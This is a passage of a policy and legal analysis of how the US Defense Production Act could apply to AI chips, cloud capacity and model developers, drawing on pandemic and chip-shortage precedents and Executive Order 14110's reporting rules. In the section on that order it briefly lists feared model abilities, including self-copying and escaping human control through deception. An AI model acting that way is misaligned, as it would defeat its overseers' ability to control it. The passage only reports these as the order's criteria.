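The parts in shortest supply mostly come from abroad. TSMC makes the wafers, largely in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The vendor can write DO-A7 on its order to a Taiwanese factory, but the DPA gives the American government no power to make that factory fill the order before Apple's. Micron is American, but it has made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan. A rating can apply to TSMC's factory in Arizona, but when Nvidia showed the first wafer for one of its leading accelerators from that factory in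 October 2025, the advanced packaging still took place in Taiwan.

The Defense Department has signed security-of-supply arrangements with allies including Japan and South Korea, under which each side encourages its companies to give the other's defence orders priority. The companies take part voluntarily. Taiwan had no such arrangement at the end of 2024.

Making and packaging an advanced chip takes several months, so even a cooperative factory could do little to fill an order due within one quarter. The department's 20,000 accelerators would have to come from chips that already exist or are well into production, so the order would not increase the world's supply.

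### The same order for rented capacity

The department might instead rent 20,000 accelerators for ninety days from the hypothetical cloud company with 100,000 on one site. At $2 per accelerator per hour, this would cost $86.4 million, far less than buying the chips. The order would not depend on foreign factories, because the chips are already running in the United States. It could take effect in weeks, or in hours under the emergency rules.

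The cloud company rents 80,000 accelerators to an AI developer and 20,000 by the hour, so the order would use up exactly its hourly pool. Hospitals, universities and start-ups would have to find capacity elsewhere, and there may be little available. The company may prefer to displace these customers rather than the developer, whose contract is worth more and lasts longer.

It could also take the 20,000 from the developer. If the training run needed all 80,000 for ninety days, losing a quarter of them for those ninety days would delay its end by 22.5 days. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the run slows in proportion and moves to a smaller cluster without trouble. Engineers have to rearrange a large run to fit fewer chips, and they could lose several more days if the rearranging goes badly.

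A chip customer who is pushed aside gets the same chips later, but when the cloud company gives an hour of computing to the Defense Department, the start-up that wanted it loses that hour and may never get a substitute. The developer has a better chance of making up the time because its contract lasts three years, but only if the cloud company has spare accelerators afterwards.

The ban on charging more would also be harder to apply. If the company rents at $1.50 on a three-year contract and $2.50 by the hour, the company and the department could reasonably disagree about which price is comparable to that of a ninety-day rental. The difference on this order is $43 million.

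A rating on cloud time would also do little to bring in more chips. The regulations define production equipment to include costly, long-lasting equipment used to provide services, which seems to cover accelerators in a data centre. The cloud company therefore could not use the rating to get new accelerators ahead of other buyers without specific authority. It could use a rating for repairs and spare parts, which have their own programme code, H7.

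### What the displaced customers can claim

If customers whose orders are displaced claim breach of contract, the cloud company or chip vendor has a strong defence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company is not liable for anything that results "directly or indirectly from compliance" with the rules. This protection holds even if a court later finds the government's order invalid. The Act contains a similar provision.

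Suppliers have a good reason to comply with a rated order first and argue afterwards. A vendor that fills a dubious order is protected against claims from its other customers, while one that wrongly refuses has broken the law. Most executives will probably fill the order even if their lawyers doubt it is valid.

The extent of the protection from liability is a little uncertain. In the chip example, the vendor had to find 20,000 units, but it chose to take all 10,000 belonging to the small buyers. A university might argue that its loss resulted from that choice and not from the rating. The words "directly or indirectly" favour the vendor, as does a case from the Vietnam War. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over late jet deliveries, and a jury awarded it about $24.5 million. A federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976, accepting that both formal ratings and informal government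 pressure to put military work first could excuse the delays.

Foreign customers might do better, because an American statute cannot stop a court in London or Frankfurt from hearing a claim under a contract governed by local law. The vendor would then need a clause excusing delays caused by government action, which large suppliers usually insist on.

The government probably owes the displaced customers nothing either. In 1918 it requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a buyer called Omnia lost its contract to buy steel below the market price. The Supreme Court ruled against Omnia in 1923 because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. An AI developer that lost a quarter of its rented accelerators would be in a similar position. It could stop paying for them, but it would have no obvious way to recover the cost of finishing its model three weeks late.

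### Allocation, the part that agencies rarely use

Everything above concerns the government as a customer. Allocation would also give it power over the other 80,000 accelerators, but there is very little experience to show how that would work. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a law professor at Syracuse University and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that officials have barely used allocation since the Korean War. Baker described its broad wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

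Courts have barely tested the limits of the power. Rozenshtein notes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used it during the pandemic to redirect medical supplies, but few companies in seventy years have had reason to challenge it. In a dispute over those limits, the government can point to the words "upon such conditions", and a company can answer that judges look hard at a very old power when an official suddenly finds a large new use for it.

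The procedure for allocation is stricter than for ratings. Contracting officers across the government can sign rated orders, but an allocation order needs the signature of an authorised Commerce official, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce's stated policy is to use allocation only when priority ratings cannot meet defence needs, or would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. In the chip example, two agencies competing for a total of 110,000 accelerators from a supply of 100,000 might meet that condition, but one order for 20,000 would not.

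The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a company to accept and comply with an allocation order, without the optional grounds for refusal that apply to ratings. If the company cannot comply fully, it must tell Commerce at once, explain why, and do as much as it can in the meantime. It must also keep the terms it offered before. If officials allocated 20,000 rented accelerators to vaccine researchers, for example, the cloud company could not respond to losing its usual customers by raising the price.

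### Renewals, and what survives a lapse

The powers to rate and allocate depend on Congress renewing the DPA, which it has lately done for a few months at a time. The last long extension, passed in 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, expired on 30 September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law in November extended the DPA to 30 January 2026 after a lapse of about six weeks. By late February Congress had extended it again, to 30 September 2026.

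The extension of the DPA to 11 December came in H.R. 6500, which began as a bill on duty-free imports from Africa. The Senate replaced its text with a package of stopgap spending and extensions, which the House took up on 1 September, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The DPA clause changed only the expiry date.

Members of Congress have proposed many amendments to the Defense Production Act (DPA). Bills in the previous Congress would have sped up permits for DPA projects and barred the use of the Act for electric vehicles and solar panels. The Defense Department asked to carry over more money in the DPA's fund. A Senate bill, S. 1452, would have extended the Act by one year without other changes. None of these proposals dealt with computing. H.R. 7688, the House bill that would require a declared emergency, would have more effect on an order for accelerators.

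At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecast full-year spending bills, another stopgap into January or March 2027, or a mixture of the two. Any of these could include a DPA extension. The annual defence bill could too, but in mid-November Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

Four sections of the Act do not expire: the liability shield, the rules for voluntary agreements, the limits on using the Act for wage and price controls, and the power to review foreign investments. A supplier that had obeyed a rated order before the rest of the Act lapsed would therefore keep its protection against claims from displaced customers.

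The military may still be able to issue ratings when the DPA lapses, because DPAS rests partly on the Selective Service Act and related statutes, which have no end date. President George H. W. Bush delegated those powers to Commerce on 8 January 1991, when the DPA had lapsed and the Gulf War was days away. Haynes Boone's advice that agencies could not issue new ratings during the 2025 lapse may therefore be too strong for some military goods. A president could try the same route for a military order of accelerators, but its use would be limited because the Selective Service Act imposes a wait on large orders and it is doubtful that the Act covers rented computing time.

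## Medical supplies in the pandemic and the chip shortage of 2021

The largest recent non-military use of the DPA came during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which bought many of the scarce medical supplies, had little practice using the act. HHS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that only three of their 20 contracting officers had experience with Title I.

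Agencies put priority ratings on 73 pandemic contracts and orders up to September 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Of these, 25 were for supplies such as ventilators and respirators, 20 for vaccine supplies such as syringes, 17 for vaccines and treatments, and 11 for tests. The Defense Department issues more than 73 ratings in a typical hour, but a single pandemic contract could take up a company's whole output.

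### General Motors and the ventilators

On 17 and 18 March 2020 a group called Stop the Spread set up calls between General Motors (GM) and Ventec, a small ventilator maker near Seattle. GM had a car electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, that it could convert. By 27 March the two companies had been working for over a week, and GM thought it could build 10,000 ventilators a month starting in April.

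That day, in *Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production Act of 1950*, Trump (2020) told the health secretary to make GM "accept, perform, and prioritize" ventilator contracts, leaving the number of ventilators to the secretary and setting no price. He called the negotiations productive in his *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order* (2020) but complained that GM "was wasting time".

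Krisher (2020) reported in *Trump issues order in effort to force General Motors to produce ventilators* that the government was negotiating with Ventec, not GM. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had asked Ventec several times that week how many ventilators it could build and at what price, but had not made a decision. Ventec's chief strategy officer said this could slow production because the company did not know how many to make. At least some of the delay therefore came from the government.

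HHS announced a contract with GM on 8 April. GM would supply 30,000 ventilators by the end of August for $489.4 million, including 6,132 by 1 June, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. About four-fifths would arrive in the summer, after the first wave of patients in New York had peaked.

The order may have saved the government some money, but it is hard to judge how much. The contract works out at about $16,300 a ventilator. Ventec had put the cost at about $18,000, but a distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs $16,800 for the same device a year earlier, according to Today's Medical Developments' *GM wins $489 million ventilator contract*. GM had also said before the contract that it would work at cost.

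The Defense Production Act order probably helped GM more by securing parts than by compelling production. Michigan Public (2020) reported that GM had said it would build the ventilators whether or not the government compelled it, but the order's priority rating also put GM ahead of its suppliers' other customers. Trump extended similar help to six other ventilator makers on 2 April, according to The Hill's *GM to produce 30,000 ventilators under $500M Defense Production Act contract*. A ventilator needs hundreds of parts, and manufacturers around the world were trying to buy them that month.

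The first ventilators reached hospitals in April, and the 30,000th left the plant on 31 August, according to General Motors (2020). The work took 154 days, an average of just under 6,000 ventilators a month. By then demand had fallen so far that HHS had cut back two of its other ventilator contracts.

Because GM was willing, no court had to decide whether the DPA can force a carmaker to make something it has never sold. Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse a rated order for a product it does not provide, and an unwilling company would surely have cited that rule.

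### 3M and the export dispute

American factories made about 46 million N95 respirators a month in March 2020, mostly for builders and miners. HHS and FEMA put priority ratings on orders for about 889 million of these and similar masks, more than a year and a half of output at that rate, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020). 3M, the largest American maker, received seven of the 12 rated contracts and orders.

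On 2 April Trump told officials to use the Act to get respirators from 3M. The White House also asked the company to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly the next day, saying that it was a major supplier to hospitals there and that the United States could end up with fewer respirators if other governments retaliated.

The two sides settled on 6 April. 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its factory in China, and to keep exporting to Canada and Latin America. A FEMA official later told GAO that the agency had received 166.5 million by 10 September.

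The DPA gave the US government no authority over a factory in China, but 3M owned the factory and could direct its output as long as the Chinese government let the goods leave. An American chip designer has less control over TSMC's output because it is only one of TSMC's customers. The imported respirators also came from a world supply that was already short, so hospitals elsewhere presumably went without.

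### The rule on exports of protective equipment

On 10 April, FEMA published an allocation rule covering respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves. Customs officers could hold an export shipment while FEMA decided whether to release it or keep it for American use, weighing domestic need against the effect on supply chains and on relations with other countries.

The rule had wide exceptions. For example, a manufacturer could keep supplying its long-standing foreign customers if it had sold at least 80 per cent of its American output of that product to buyers in the United States over the previous year. FEMA added more exemptions on 21 April, including shipments to Canada and Mexico. These exceptions reduced the risk of retaliation but also let much of the normal trade continue.

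This allocation order was the only one issued in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, compared with more than 2.5 million priority ratings, according to GAO's June 2025 review, *Defense Production Act*. FEMA officials said it was also the first American allocation order for finished products, as earlier ones covered raw materials. In April 2020, HHS used the power to make two American companies sell it shipments of masks they had imported. The rule expired in June 2021.

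The export limits that began in April 2020 could keep medical supplies in the country but could not increase production. In September 2020, FEMA still had unmet requests for 149.3 million nitrile gloves, 15.8 million surgical masks and 2.7 million medical respirators. The United States imported almost all its nitrile gloves, so limiting exports could do little about that shortage.

### Vaccine ingredients and the patients who waited

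From the summer of 2020, agencies used ratings mainly for vaccines, treatments and tests. They rated six vaccine manufacturing contracts, and each company could pass its rating on to the makers of filters, tubing and the sterile plastic bags used to grow cells. Vaccine makers told GAO that the ratings kept their supplies steady, but one warned that ratings could reduce the supply of other lifesaving products, such as the seasonal flu vaccine.

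Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza, an infusion for thyroid eye disease, and paid the contract manufacturer Catalent to make it. In December 2020, priority-rated vaccine orders took up the production slots that Horizon had booked. Horizon ran short of the drug, and patients had to wait until the spring for supplies to recover.

Horizon was in much the same position as the hypothetical start-ups in the cloud example, since Catalent sells time on its equipment. The Act's liability shield probably covered Catalent, as the Congressional Research Service said it would cover Pfizer and its suppliers.

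Foreign vaccine makers also lost out. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Biden to lift an "embargo" on raw materials. The administration correctly replied that it had no export ban. But American suppliers had to fill rated orders first, and every filter and bag was already committed, so the effect on foreign customers was much the same. Later that month the United States agreed to send the institute some of what it needed. In June it removed the ratings for the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, none of which American regulators had authorised.

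Ratings also became less effective when too many companies held them, as in 1942. Ventilators and N95 respirators both use meltblown fabric, a fine plastic filter material. An HHS official told GAO that more than ten companies with ratings were trying to buy it at the same time in 2020. Officials had to help them find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric.

Agencies then began meeting to check for such conflicts before they issued ratings. For instance, they considered whether a rating on liquid oxygen for hospitals would leave too little for water treatment plants and rocket launch sites, which also use it. A rating on accelerators would require the same kind of check, although ranking two AI projects would be harder than ranking hospitals and weapons laboratories.

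### Why carmakers did not go to the front of the queue

Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020, when showrooms closed. Chip manufacturers sold the capacity to makers of laptops, phones and games consoles. Car sales recovered sooner than expected, and by early 2021 carmakers were idling plants because they lacked chips that often cost a few dollars. In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce the industry's output that year by 7.7 million vehicles.

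Carmakers pressed Washington for help with the chip shortage. In May 2021 a coalition that included chip manufacturers, Apple, Google and Microsoft asked Congress not to intervene while the industry corrected the imbalance between supply and demand.

The administration did not use the DPA to put carmakers first, probably for several reasons. The older production lines that make chips for cars also make them for medical devices and network equipment, so giving carmakers priority would have moved the shortage to other industries. Most of those lines were also abroad. The Congressional Research Service had observed that the Act probably could not procure medical goods best obtained from other countries, and the same difficulty applied to chips.

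Priority powers would also have been legally difficult to use for the car industry. A priority rating has to serve national defence, and family cars are a poor fit even under the broad modern definition. An order directing chips through the civilian market would have needed the stricter findings of scarcity and hardship. Because a chip can take three months or more to make, the chips would have reached the car plants late even if an order had succeeded.

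Officials made diplomatic requests instead. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in May that she was pressing Taiwan and TSMC to give American carmakers priority. Germany and Japan had made similar requests to Taiwan. TSMC said it would make about 60 per cent more microcontrollers, the small processors that cars use in large numbers, in 2021 than in 2020. It had commercial reasons to do this anyway, so it is unclear how much the diplomacy contributed.

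### Commerce asks the chip companies for data

By the autumn officials suspected that some buyers were hoarding, but they lacked the market data to check. On 24 September 2021 Commerce published a request for information, with responses due by 8 November. It asked chip manufacturers which products had the largest backlogs, how much stock they held, how long customers waited, and how they divided output among customers when they could not meet demand. It also asked them for each product's three largest customers and their shares of sales. It asked buyers to describe their own orders and shortages.

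Answering was voluntary, but Raimondo said publicly that she had other ways to require the data and would use them if companies did not cooperate. The DPA lets Commerce compel answers to industry surveys, though GAO says these usually take 12 to 24 months. It was less clear how far that power extended to records in Taiwan or South Korea. Foreign manufacturers still had reason to cooperate, because many of their largest customers were American and they hoped for American subsidies.

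The question about customers was the most contentious. A chip manufacturer that discloses who buys what, and how much, exposes its customers' plans and weakens its own position in price negotiations. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, told American officials that the request was too broad and covered trade secrets. Taiwanese officials said their companies would not hand over confidential customer data without consent.

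The companies answered by the deadline but withheld the most sensitive information, which was about their customers. TSMC said it had disclosed no customer-specific data, and Samsung and SK Hynix also left out customer details. Commerce accepted the omissions and never carried out the threat. It received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every large chip manufacturer.

Commerce published its findings in January 2022:

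- The median chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days.
- Median demand was about 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019.
- Most chip plants were running at 90 per cent of capacity or more.
- The worst shortages were in older kinds of chip, including microcontrollers and analogue chips, and the main bottleneck was the capacity to make wafers.

The inventory figures made widespread hoarding look unlikely, although a few large hoarders might not affect the median. Buyers held so little stock that a factory closure of a week or two in Asia could stop production in Michigan.

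Giving carmakers priority could have achieved little because chip plants had so little spare capacity. A plant running at 90 per cent can raise its output by at most about 11 per cent, and in practice by less, because machines need maintenance. Almost every extra chip for a carmaker would therefore have come from another customer. The government obtained the capacity figures in under four months with a threat and a questionnaire, without a formal order. It did not get the names of the customers, which an official would have needed to decide whose chips to take.

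### What happened when money came with the order

A priority can move existing supply within days or weeks, but it adds capacity only if somebody builds it. GM went from a phone call to finished ventilators in a month, but it already had a plant, workers idled by the pandemic, and a design that Ventec was selling. The government added a contract worth nearly half a billion dollars. Owners of working accelerators in 2026 rarely have comparable idle resources.

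The government also paid directly for new capacity. By September 2021 it had spent about $3.1 billion on 60 projects, of which only six, worth about $200 million, used DPA money. Nineteen of the 60 were complete by then, eighteen months into the pandemic. Officials expected 29 more to be finished by September 2022 and the last 12 by September 2024.

| Product | Federal awards by September 2020 | Planned extra output a year | What followed |
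|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | $278.7 million | 822 million | Domestic capacity exceeded estimated demand by May 2021 |
| Nitrile gloves | $22.4 million | 450 million | The country still imported almost all its gloves in 2021; ten later projects were due by September 2024 |
| Test swabs | $136.7 million | 953 million | One company that had received DPA money closed a swab site in late 2023, when demand fell |

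Respirators are the strongest evidence for combining money with priority. Monthly output rose from 46 million to 281 million in a little over a year. The four government-funded projects accounted for a little over 50 million of that increase, and manufacturers' own investment explains much of the rest. Federal purchases probably encouraged that investment too, because the manufacturers held rated orders for hundreds of millions of respirators when they made it. Even so, the factories needed more than a year to catch up, although the industry already existed and a respirator is simple compared with an accelerator.

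Five of six companies that received money told GAO that the funding had let them expand faster, and three said they would not have invested without it. GAO cautioned that its small sample could not represent the industry, and recipients have a reason to praise a subsidy. The glove projects are a less encouraging example, because they had to start an industry almost from nothing.

Money for chip factories took even longer. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, in August 2022, when demand for phones and computers was already falling. The Commerce Department did not finalise its award of up to $1.5 billion to GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer that makes chips for cars, until November 2024. DPA money would also have been hard to direct to the main bottlenecks, because Title III of the DPA covers suppliers in the United States and, on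 certain conditions, in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but not TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

In February 2023, without waiting for the subsidies, GM signed a long-term agreement with GlobalFoundries that reserved production capacity for its suppliers at a factory in upstate New York.

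## The 2023 order that made AI developers report training runs

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce ninety days to start requiring reports from companies that were building the most powerful models, and Biden cited the DPA as his authority. Developers did not need permission to train a model, but they had to tell the government what they were doing. In 2021, by contrast, the Commerce Department had threatened to compel answers from chip companies and then accepted what they chose to send.

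### Who had to report, and on what

The order covered two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, what Biden called "dual-use foundation models". According to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), they had to report:

- training work under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
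- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and any safety measures the company had taken.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order did not require companies to run such tests during that period, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

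The second group was anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster, including individuals and universities. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. In a separate part of the order, Biden told Commerce to draft rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model turned on what the model could do. It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security, such as helping non-experts to make chemical or nuclear weapons, or escaping human control through deception. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model. But a developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will have these abilities, while it does know how many chips it has booked. Biden therefore set interim thresholds in section 4.2(b), which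 Commerce could replace:

| What was measured | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total computation used to train a model | More than 10^26 operations |
| The same, for a model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations |
| Computing capacity of a cluster in one data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits a second | 10^20 operations a second, in theory |

### What the thresholds meant in practice

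A cluster at the capacity threshold, running at its full theoretical rate, would reach the model threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. It would reach the biological threshold in under 17 minutes.

Real training runs are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 per cent of the theoretical rate, the same cluster would need 29 days. In the invented example from earlier, the developer's run on 80,000 accelerators would cross 10^26 after 36 of its ninety days. A cluster with 20,000 of those accelerators would be below the capacity threshold but could still reach 10^26 in a little under five months. The developer would have had to report that run, even though the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster.

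The order also did not specify which measure of chip speed to use. Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator at the time, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough. Nvidia's advertised speeds double again if the chip can skip multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity, which lowers the number to about 25,000.

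Developers rarely publish how much computation they use. OpenAI gave a figure for GPT-3 and Meta gave one for Llama 3.1, but the other numbers below are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, and could be far from the true values.

| Model | Release | Training operations | Time on a threshold cluster at full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 52 minutes |
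| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.4 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 5.8 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 days |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | About 4 × 10^26 | About 46 days |

No publicly known model had exceeded the reporting threshold when Biden signed the order, so in practice the reports would cover the next generation of models. Grok 3 was probably the first public model above the threshold. xAI released the model four weeks after the order ended, but seems to have done most of the training while the order was in force.

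Total computation is a rough guide to what a model can do. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticised the use of computing thresholds. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 in 2025 than it had for the weaker GPT-4.5, which gives the critics some support. Still, computation is one of the few things a developer can state, and an official can check, before a model exists.

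### The survey power in section 705

The legal basis was section 705 of the DPA. It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. According to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power includes studies of whether the American industrial base can support national defence.

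Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data.

Commerce, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had used this power for years to survey defence-related industries. Anyone who receives a BIS survey must answer it in full and on time. If a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it, and a company that defies the court risks punishment for contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalty as disobeying a rated order: a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a company that could afford 100,000 accelerators, but the prison term would matter to its executives.

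Under these rules, a company cannot withhold its customers' names by citing a confidentiality agreement, and BIS treats an aggregate answer to a specific question as noncompliance. The chip manufacturers that left out customer details in 2021 could not have done so under a compulsory survey, at least for their American operations. In the invented example, the cloud company would have to name its tenant if BIS asked.

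BIS treats every answer as confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose it unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence, and an official who wilfully leaks an answer faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to give one. It is less clear how widely BIS may share answers within the government. A 1953 provision expressly barred disclosing price-control records to other federal agencies, but Congress deleted it in 1992, and the remaining text mentions only publication and disclosure.

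The information power may also outlast the rest of the Act. Section 705 lets the president use it while the DPA is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If Congress let the Act lapse on 11 December 2026, under that wording a president could still demand reports until December 2028 but could not issue new ratings under the Act. A company could argue that section 705 would lapse too, because Congress did not exempt it from expiry.

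### The first survey and the proposed quarterly reports

BIS issued its first AI survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. The survey was mandatory and went to companies that officials had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the kind of models the order described.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify BIS by email each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the capacity threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had thirty days to answer, fourteen to correct an incomplete reply and seven to clear up any remaining issues. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

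A developer planning to start a ninety-day run on 1 March would have had to tell BIS by the previous 15 October, and BIS could have had detailed answers by late November, more than three months before the run began. The proposed rule gave officials no power to delay the run, but they would have known which company to approach if they had found such a power elsewhere.

BIS also proposed changes to the thresholds. It would have excluded sparsity from the count of operations and raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It would also have removed the wording that limited a cluster to a single data centre, which might have brought in sites joined by very fast links. Any training run above 10^26 operations would have triggered reporting, whatever the model could do. "Training" included later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's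 ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. Biological models were to have a separate survey.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. This range was strangely wide given that the agency had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though it may have wanted to protect confidential answers. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

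### Industry study or regulation by survey

Few of the companies building these models were defence contractors in the ordinary sense, and critics doubted that a law about defence production could apply to them. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called the reporting requirement "overreach". No company seems to have challenged it in court, so no judge has ruled on the arguments.

The government's best textual point is that section 705 applies to "any person". The section does not require a defence contract, and BIS does not list the lack of one as a ground for exemption. When BIS wrote its general survey rules, in the Federal Register (2015), it said that even a remote connection to the industry under study was enough, such as that of a raw-material supplier several transactions away from the finished product. This seems right for a study of capacity, because officials who want to know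 whether industry could supply something in a crisis have to ask firms that do not yet supply it.

BIS then had to connect AI models to defence. It argued that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need more powerful models to stay competitive. It said officials therefore needed to know who was building such models and whether the models were reliable and secure against attack. BIS added that officials also needed to know about dangerous abilities, since hostile states or terrorists might misuse the models. This last argument is the weakest. A government could say the same about almost any dangerous technology, and knowing whether a model can copy itself does little to help officials assess the country's capacity to produce weapons.

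The critics' best argument also comes from the text. Congress granted the power for "the enforcement or the administration" of the DPA, so a demand for information has to serve something else the Act allows. BIS was not preparing a rated order or a subsidy for AI models, but it said the reports would help it decide whether to stimulate their development, which Title III could fund. That connects the reports to the Act, but it only weakly justifies questions about safety tests.

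A second textual argument concerns the word "studies". BIS's regulations define a survey as a request that supports both an assessment of an industry and the development of "a corresponding study". A study normally ends with a report, but the proposed rule created a duty with no end date, and BIS described its purpose as an "ongoing assessment". The government could answer that the 2003 sentence says the power "includes" industry studies, which implies it covers other things, and that section 705 expressly allows the president to proceed by regulation.

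The government probably had the better case for the January 2024 survey, which was a single questionnaire about an industry that the armed forces were starting to depend on. The quarterly system would have been harder to defend because it looked much more like ordinary safety supervision. Critics could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political weight. That argument would have been hard to win when only 5,000 hours of paperwork were at stake, but it would be much stronger against an attempt to use the reports as a first step towards licensing.

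The First Amendment raises a separate objection because it limits the government's power to compel speech. In September 2024, a week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court ruled for the social media company X against a California reporting law. The law made large platforms tell the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought this was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to express views on contested subjects. An AI developer could similarly object to having to describe its "safety objectives" or say whether its model could influence events.

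The objection is weaker against most of the 2023 reports. BIS had to keep the answers it received secret, whereas California published what the platforms submitted, and the location of a cluster is a fact, not an opinion. Companies already give the government much factual information in confidence, from tax returns to safety data. In 2011 another appeals court rejected an investment firm's free-speech claim that it could refuse to disclose its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A developer would have had its best chance challenging the questions that called for judgements about risk.

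### After the order ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Comments on the proposed rule had closed in October 2024, and BIS never made it final. The rule would have added the quarterly reporting duty as section 702.7, but the regulations on surveys still ended at section 702.6 in the summer of 2026, as Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 702* shows.

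Trump cancelled Biden's instruction, but section 705 and the general survey rules stayed in force, so Commerce could send AI developers another compulsory survey without a new statute. In 2023 and 2024, it took 88 days from the president's signature to send one. Rozenshtein thinks the episode has also made it harder for an AI company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI.

Trump's own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409, encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to the most advanced ones for 30 days before public release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, which he signed on 2 June 2026, expressly rules out licensing or mandatory clearance before release. An earlier draft set a period of up to 90 days, but the White House withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because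 Trump worried about competition from Chinese models. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the final order kept the draft's classified government review of the models.

The 2026 arrangement goes further than Biden's in one respect, since officials can test the model themselves instead of reading the company's account of its tests. But they get access only when a model is nearly ready for release, while the 2023 reports covered training runs that had not started and clusters that might never train a reportable model. The 2026 requests are also voluntary, and the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to decline.

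Some lawmakers have since used Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations without relying on his legal basis. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of models trained with more computation than that to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, a hundred times the maximum fine under section 705. California used the same threshold in a law passed that month, which requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. Because these duties would rest on new legislation, they would not have to qualify as an industry study.

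The new information powers in H.R. 7688, the main bill to renew the DPA, mostly concern how federal agencies plan to use the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. Legis1, a legislative tracking service, reports that the bill would also set up a subcommittee of officials to assess how AI and other new technologies affect defence supply chains. This subcommittee might well want a survey of AI developers. The bill would extend the Act's expiring powers to September 2031.

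## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic

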